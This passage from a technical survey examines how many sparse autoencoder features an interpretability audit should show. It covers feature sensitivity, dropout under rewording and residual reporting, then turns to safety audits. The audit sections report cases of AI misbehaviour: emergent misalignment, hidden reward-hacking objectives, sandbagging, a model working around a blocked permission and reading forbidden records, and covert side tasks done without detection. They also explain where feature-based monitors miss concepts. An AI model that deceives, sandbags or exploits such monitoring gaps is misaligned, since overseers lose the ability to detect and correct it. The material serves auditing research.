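Average scores were steadier, and on the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. An auditor can therefore reasonably compare average scores at different values of k if the scoring procedure stays the same, but shouldn't use one score to decide whether a particular feature is clear enough to show. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring and treating the results with caution if agreement is below 0.5.

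### Clear features that fail to appear

A feature with a clear label can still be inactive on texts that fit the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to the ones that activate it. They gave a language model 15 activating texts for each feature, asked for 10 similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature.

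In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about a million features, 1,347 of the features tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. Absorption is one known cause of these low activation rates.

The new texts don't seem to be the problem. People who didn't know where each text came from judged 62 new texts that had not activated a feature. They rated 79% of these as indistinguishable from the feature's activating texts, compared with 83% for texts that had activated it.

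### Rewording and the cutoff

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features stay active when someone paraphrases the input. They trained three TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small for each combination of dictionary width (3,072, 6,144 or 12,288) and active-feature budget (32, 64 or 128). GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and people checked that they kept the meaning.

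The main results are for "rare" features, meaning those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. As k rose from 32 to 64 to 128, the probability that a rare feature stayed active fell from 0.645 to 0.591 to 0.497, averaged over the widths. Width made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction improved as k rose. At the largest width, the squared error fell from 1.35 to 0.89, so someone choosing k by reconstruction would have picked the SAE whose rare features were least stable.

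Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to many features scoring close to the cutoff. They call an input near-cutoff if the scores of the last selected feature and the first rejected one differ by less than 0.01. The share of such inputs rose from 10% to 27% to 54% as k increased. They also measured each feature's margin, its score minus the cutoff, and sorted the selected features by margin into eight equal groups. The table shows five of these groups for the SAE with 12,288 features and k = 128.

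| Margin | Average rank before rewording | Average rank after | Share that dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | 120 | 156 | 94.1% |
| 0.56 to 0.88 | 72 | 99 | 67.7% |
| 1.3 to 2.1 | 41 | 57 | 20.3% |
| 2.1 to 4.5 | 26 | 38 | 8.0% |
| Above 4.5 | 10 | 13 | 0.6% |

Across all eight groups, about half of the 128 selected features dropped out, but only about 4% of those in the quarter with the largest margins did. A reader can therefore trust the top of the list much more than the bottom, at least to survive rewording.

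The pattern also appears outside TopK SAEs, in a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-9B. There, the margin is the distance to a feature's own threshold, and the dropout rate fell from 61.8% for the smallest margins to 1.5% for the largest.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a feature dropping out isn't always a fault, because some rare features encode wording rather than meaning. In one of their examples, the opening of a text changed from "Story highlights Tyka Nelson says" to "Tyka Nelson reveals". A feature for the "Story highlights" heading on news pages should disappear after that change.

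Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in each text before testing stability, so the dropout rates may differ for a single token's activation. Quadrupling k also makes the average feature active up to four times as often, so the "rare" group contains different features at each value of k. This could explain part of the fall in sensitivity.

### Repairing the order of features

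Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem in training. Their loss penalises the SAE when a feature that is active on the original text doesn't score higher than the features that rank just below the cutoff on the paraphrase. On 1,712 new pairs of texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 and hardly changed reconstruction error. Simply widening the gap at the cutoff roughly quadrupled the error and made rare features less stable.

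The repair did less for other models. It raised sensitivity by 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and lowered it by 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B, where fewer features were close to the cutoff to begin with. In a further check on rare features, the share that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 69% to 76%, but the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text rose almost as much, from 45% to 51%. Part of the gain may just come from features being active more often, although another check in the paper found few false positives on unrelated text.

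### Why two studies disagree about L0

Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with sensitivity rising slightly at higher L0. They also found that sensitivity fell with width, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

Tian and colleagues mostly started from the texts on which a feature was strongest, so they tested whether it responds to clear cases of its concept. Huang and colleagues started from whatever features were active on a text, including those only just strong enough to be included. A higher budget could easily help with clear cases while adding marginal features that are active inconsistently. Huang's test is closer to what an auditor needs when explaining one activation, while Tian's is more useful for judging whether a label describes a feature in general.

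Changes to the surrounding text also affect the list. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) used 27 SAEs from eight language models to compare the active features at the same token in different versions of a prompt. Adding an irrelevant sentence at the start, such as "The office window was closed before lunch", switched off 47% of the active features on average. Extra punctuation switched off 19%, and replacing a less important word switched off 13%. Some of these changes are correct, because the activation may now contain information about the office window. But a reader who sees half the list change shouldn't assume that the model understands the original request differently.

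### Showing a short list without deleting features

Suppose an encoder selects 128 features and the reader has time for ten. The analyst can keep all 128 in the reconstruction, show ten with their margins, and add an entry for everything else. This changes only the display. Deleting the other 118 features would make the reconstruction worse, the remaining strengths might need refitting, and the faithfulness measured with 128 features would no longer apply.

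In the earlier yes-or-no example, the activation was 10d₁ + 5d₂ + d₃, and the model answered "yes" because the score was above zero. If the encoder's cutoff is 0.5 and the display has room for two features, the reader would see this:

| Entry | Strength | Margin | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 10 | 9.5 | +1 |
| d₂ | 5 | 4.5 | −2 |
| Everything else (one feature) | 1 | 0.5 | +3 |

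Deleting d₃ would leave a score of −1 and the wrong answer. Hiding it keeps the score at 2, and the last row shows that the largest effect comes from something the list doesn't name. Readers might still give that row too little weight, because people find simple explanations convincing.

The entry should also show the sum of the hidden effects' absolute values, as well as their net sum. Otherwise, two hidden features with effects of +3 and −3 would appear as zero, and readers would overlook them.

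The features grouped under "everything else" can have a large combined effect. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers on SAE features to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, then measured how changes to the prompt affected the classifiers' scores. On new versions of the prompts, the 20 features that had changed most consistently accounted for 43% of the total effect in Gemma 3 4B and 56% in Llama 3.1 8B, which would have left 57% and 44% under "everything else". Features chosen by their effect on the classifier accounted for more than 90%, so the choice of features to display can matter a lot even when the list is short.

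The residual needs its own row because a reader can open the hidden features and read their labels but can't do that with the residual. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe a precedent, IBD, which explains image classifiers by writing each prediction as a sum of concept vectors and a residual vector.

Raw margins are hard to interpret because each SAE has its own scale. In Huang and colleagues' GPT-2 SAE, about 90% of features with a margin of around 0.3 dropped out after rewording, compared with about half in the JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Showing the dropout rate measured for the same SAE at each feature's margin would be more useful.

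Displaying only some of the selected features adds a second cutoff. In the GPT-2 table, features that ranked about 26th fell to about 38th on average after rewording. Only 8% of them left the selected 128, but many more would drop out of a display of the top 32. The auditor should check the selected features that aren't displayed before concluding that a concept has disappeared.

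## Feature counts in safety audits

Safety auditors look for signs that a model deceives people, cheats on tasks or otherwise behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. They can use a list of features to search for problems nobody has thought of, to confirm a suspected problem, or to support a claim that a problem is absent. These uses call for different numbers of features because mistakes have different consequences in each.

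Suppose listing a spurious feature costs C_s and missing a real one costs C_m. Listing a feature lowers the expected cost if the chance that it is real exceeds

C_s / (C_s + C_m).

When an auditor is searching for problems, a spurious feature might waste an hour, while a missed one could let a dangerous model through. If a miss is 199 times as bad, the auditor should list every feature with more than a 0.5% chance of being real, even if most of them turn out to be spurious. When the auditor is confirming a cause, a spurious feature could lead the developer to fix the wrong thing. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the list is much shorter. When the auditor is claiming that something is absent, a missed feature can make the claim false, while a spurious one only prompts another check. The auditor then needs a low threshold and also has to test the residual, which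 may contain concepts the dictionary lacks.

Most of the published audits below average each feature's strength over many tokens, rank the features by how much those averages changed, and examine the top of the ranking. Their counts are therefore the number of features examined in a whole audit, not a k chosen for each activation. The SAE's own selection rule still matters, because a feature it never selects has an average of zero before and after, so it shows no change.

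### Tracing misbehaviour to features

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied this in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose average activation on 44 test prompts rose most after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each one, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned answers.

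Those ten ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by activation increase. A list of the top 100 would have contained only four of them, and a list of the top ten only one. That one, a "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect, and a list of the top nine would have left it out.

The ranking also left out features that became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at the largest decreases instead and found features for helpful assistants that had a causal link to aligned behaviour.

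Two lists of the same length can also differ in usefulness. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) took 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and used a gradient approximation to estimate how much each feature contributed to the bad answer rather than the good one. The top 100 features by this measure included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation. They found the same pattern with 148 pairs of answers in which one answer inappropriately validated a user's beliefs and the other didn't. But this ranking requires examples of the bad behaviour, so it is better suited to confirming a suspected problem than to an open-ended search.

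Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the work to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They examined the 200 features that increased most and the 200 that decreased most for each of three fine-tuning domains. Most of these responded to formatting, particular tokens or the structure of a conversation, and had nothing to do with alignment. The researchers used the labels to choose about 30 candidates per model, and 20% of these induced misalignment when steered.

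A feature's rank by change in activation didn't correlate with its steering effect. If that holds throughout the top 200, reading only the first 50 would miss about three quarters of the useful features.

The labels were more informative. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered 50 random features from the same top-200 pool in each model, also at several strengths. In three of the models, each feature's best misalignment rate averaged 0.06 to 0.20% for the random features and 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen ones. Testing the random features at several strengths matters because taking the best result makes any feature look more effective. The paper also lists each SAE's sparsity, from 50 to about 100 active features, so readers can at least see what kind of dictionary produced the ranking.

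Features may reveal some problems before behavioural tests do. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while their misalignment test still gave a score of 0%. But they already knew which feature to watch. They also ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts designed to elicit misalignment, which is a fairer test of whether a search would find the feature. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. An auditor who read all 100 labels might have noticed these features, but would have needed another way to find out what they caused.

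### Feature lists in system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares an early version of the model with the final one and lists the ten features that increased most on each of six datasets. Anthropic followed up on four of these features, including "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities", because they suggested that the model was representing test scenarios as artificial.

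These four features account for 10 of the 40 entries on the four misalignment tests. Many of the other entries concern formatting, such as colons after field names. The "fictional content" feature appears only once, in seventh place on a blackmail test, so a top-five list would have left it out.

Anthropic then suppressed these four features, six more that it had found by ad hoc methods, and four directions obtained by contrasting prompts. On 100 scenarios in which the model had never misbehaved, suppressing some of these directions raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8–9%. None of ten random features produced misaligned actions when suppressed. This is useful evidence, but with only ten controls, about a quarter of random features could still have some effect.

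Anthropic checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable between versions of the model, but its description of the comparison gives no figure for either, so readers can't tell from it how many features were active on a typical token.

To audit Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic started with a list of features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), and added others that came up during its investigations. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting groups, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most concerning ones.

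The description of this method omits the number of features, which strongly affects how often it flags ordinary transcripts. If the features are independent, the chance of flagging an ordinary transcript is about 10% with ten features, 39% with fifty and 63% with a hundred. Longer transcripts are also more likely to be flagged, because they have more chances to reach a high maximum. If tokens are roughly independent, one feature would flag about 18% of ordinary transcripts that are 20 times as long as those in the calibration set.

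Even an active feature can mislead a reader. In one case, features for policy violations and secrecy were active while Mythos Preview worked around a blocked permission. Another tool, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model was treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention, not a belief that it was wrong. In another case, strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model search for credentials less, often because it refused to continue. A feature with an alarming label therefore doesn't necessarily promote the behaviour the label describes.

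### What feature lists add to other tools

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the best-known test of whether auditors can find a concealed goal. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to hide that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) lists behavioural probes, data analysis and SAE tools as the methods used in such audits. The teams' success is therefore weak evidence of what the SAE features contributed, or of how many an auditor should read.

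AuditBench tests each auditing tool separately. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 ordinary chat access plus one extra tool. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses per run. The SAE tool took the top 50 features at every token of 50 generic prompts, which would produce 50,000 entries before any filtering if the prompts averaged 20 tokens.

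To shorten the output, a language model discarded token positions whose features didn't share a theme. This probably removed a lot of noise, but it is a risky way to filter a search. If a position had one feature for a hidden loyalty and 49 unrelated ones, it would look incoherent, and the filter could discard it even though the auditor needed it.

With chat access alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The SAE tool helped little for any type of model, while the best tool raised the success rate to 58%. That tool had another language model write varied openings for the model under audit to continue, so it didn't need access to activations.

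SAEs did help in one case. On a model that was secretly biased against AI regulation, the success rate rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16, because features about AI governance led the agent to ask about policy. But three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. On a model that cheated on programming tests, a longer list of features wouldn't have helped. The SAE tool found features about competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions and missed the cheating.

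These results come from one list length and one investigator. A more capable agent might make better use of the same 50 features, and the experiment does not show whether ten would have worked better.

The evidence from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests, is also inconclusive. The auditors didn't use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers found that in one of the underperforming models, a feature labelled as the assistant acknowledging possible errors was more active on evaluations than on ordinary chats. They still disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped. A fitting label is much easier to find among thousands of features when the answer is already known.

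Peng and colleagues explain why SAEs could be useful in a search even though they detect known concepts poorly. A detector built on SAE features can't have more information about the input than one built on the original activations. In a search, the SAE supplies candidates that researchers can test directly, without relying on the feature again. An unreliable feature therefore does less harm in a search than in a detector, which supports using longer feature lists for searches.

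AuditBench counts against this argument because its agents were also looking for unknown behaviours and still did best with other tools. Wang and colleagues reported faster progress with SAEs than with simpler ways of analysing activations, but they already knew the behaviour and could compare the model before and after a short fine-tuning run. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another method, which uses reasoning models to find unknown problems from how users respond. SAE features seem worth using as one source of leads, especially when an earlier version of the model is available, but not as a replacement for prompting the model.

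### False entries across a whole audit

The stopping rules in earlier sections control errors for one activation, but an audit covers many. For a dictionary of 16,384 features and Gaussian noise, the maximum-correlation cutoff is √(2 ln 16,384) ≈ 4.4σ. Most SAEs allow only positive strengths, so only positive matches count, and an activation of pure noise gains about 0.086 false features on average. At that rate, an auditor who reads 1,000 tokens will find about 86 false features.

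To control errors across the whole audit, the auditor has to count every comparison. Testing 16,384 features on each of 1,000 tokens takes about 16 million comparisons, so the cutoff is √(2 ln 16,384,000), or about 5.8σ. The table compares this audit with audits of the same tokens that test only features named beforehand. The last column assumes a true feature of strength 5σ at right angles to the others.

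| Features tested | Cutoff set for | Cutoff | Expected false entries in the audit | Chance of detecting the true feature at one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | Each activation | 4.4σ | 86 | 72% |
| 16,384 | The whole audit | 5.8σ | 0.07 | 22% |
| 50 named in advance | The whole audit | 4.7σ | 0.08 | 64% |
| 1 named in advance | The whole audit | 3.7σ | 0.10 | 90% |

Controlling false positives across the whole audit removes nearly all the false entries, but it also hides most occurrences of a moderately strong feature. This matters most when a concept appears only briefly. With the 5.8σ cutoff, the chance of detecting the feature at least once is 22% if it is present at one token and 99% if it is present at 20 tokens with independent noise.

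Naming features in advance is the easiest way to get both few false entries and good sensitivity, so confirmation can use a lower cutoff than a search with the same error control. This works only if the auditor chooses the features before seeing the transcripts. Picking the 50 most alarming labels from a finished list is still a search through 16,384 features.

The lenient cutoff makes more sense for an open-ended search. The auditor accepts about 86 false entries, then tests the candidates on new transcripts or by steering. Wang and colleagues similarly steered 1,000 candidates to find ten. An auditor could also use the false discovery methods described earlier to limit the expected share of false entries.

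The figure of 86 is probably too low for a real SAE, because residuals contain structure that Gaussian noise doesn't. Comparing features with unrelated tokens would be more realistic, but a whole audit would need far more data. To hold the chance of any false entry to 5%, a match would have to occur in fewer than about 1 in 330 million background tokens, compared with 1 in 330,000 for a single activation.

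### Claims of absence

In one episode in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic treated inactive features as evidence about the model's intent. Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, but the model wrote an overly broad search query and saw the answer to its task. According to Anthropic, "no concerning features were active" when the model wrote the query, which suggested that it saw the answer by accident.

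This conclusion is plausible and better supported than many like it. Features for cheating and having privileged information became active once the answer appeared, so the SAE could represent at least some relevant concepts in that transcript. But those features might not respond to planning a deliberately broad query. Readers could judge the claim better if they knew which features counted as concerning, how close they came to their cutoffs, and what the residual contained.

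An auditor reading a list of features can miss a worrying concept that is present in the activation. The dictionary may lack a feature for it, the feature may fall below the cutoff, or the auditor may not recognise it from its label. If the audit has a two-thirds chance of avoiding each of these failures, it detects the concept only about 30% of the time.

Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a transcript involves deception, and the method raises a false alarm on 5% of innocent transcripts. If the method detects 90% of deceptive transcripts, finding no worrying feature active lowers that chance to 1.2%. If it detects 30%, the same finding lowers the chance only to 7.6%.

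The earlier yes-or-no example shows why the cutoff and the residual both matter. The activation was 10d₁ + 5d₂ + d₃, and the model answered "yes". Suppose d₃ represents deception and the cutoff is 1.2. The explanation contains only d₁ and d₂, so the auditor can truthfully report that no deception feature was active. But d₃ missed the cutoff by only 0.2, and removing it changes the answer to "no". Reporting that the residual holds 0.8% of the squared length would make the omission look even safer.

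In a TopK SAE, whether a feature is absent also depends on how strongly other features score. An auditor claiming that worrying features are absent should therefore look at their scores directly, whether or not the SAE selected them.

The best way to estimate what a method misses is to run it on cases where the problem is known to be present. Models with implanted hidden behaviours, like those in AuditBench, could provide such cases, though implanted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. The share of known cases a method detects also affects how much a large audit can rule out. If a method that detects every case finds none in 1,000 independent transcripts, the problem probably affects fewer than 0.3% of transcripts, at 95% confidence. If the method detects only a tenth of cases, that limit rises to 3%.

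A feature-based claim that a behavior is absent needs to come with information about what the audit could have missed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives some of this information for a claim based on deployment monitoring. It reports that monitoring found no sandbagging or long-horizon strategic deception. The same summary says that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

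### What an audit report could state

Anthropic recommends making audits of model internals a standard part of safety testing before release, but the recommendation doesn't cover how to report feature counts. The items below are a proposal based on the problems described above.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Selection rule | The SAE's layer, dictionary size and training L0, the cutoff, and how the auditor ranked features |
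| Features examined | The number at each stage, from the full dictionary to those followed up |
| k per input | The median and range, and the value at each token that supports a finding |
| Behaviour recovered | The result with only the chosen features, with those features removed, and with the residual removed |
| Near-cutoff features | The scores and cutoffs of worrying features that narrowly missed selection |
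| Other values of k | Whether the conclusion changes at half and at twice the chosen k |
| Controls | Results for random features and for cases where the problem is known to be present |

Most of these items need only a few lines. The behaviour tests take extra runs of the model, so an auditor might reserve them for activations that support an important conclusion. The report should also name the baseline used to measure behaviour recovered.

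Results at other values of k would reveal the problem in the yes-or-no example, because the answer changes with each added feature. In a real audit, the auditor should refit the feature strengths at each k or use a dictionary trained for several values of k.

Auditors should also choose the main value of k and the cutoff before looking at the findings. If they try five values of k, each with a 5% chance of a false finding, and report only the most striking result, the chance of a false finding could be as high as 25%. Publishing all five results lets readers see whether a finding depends on one particular value of k.
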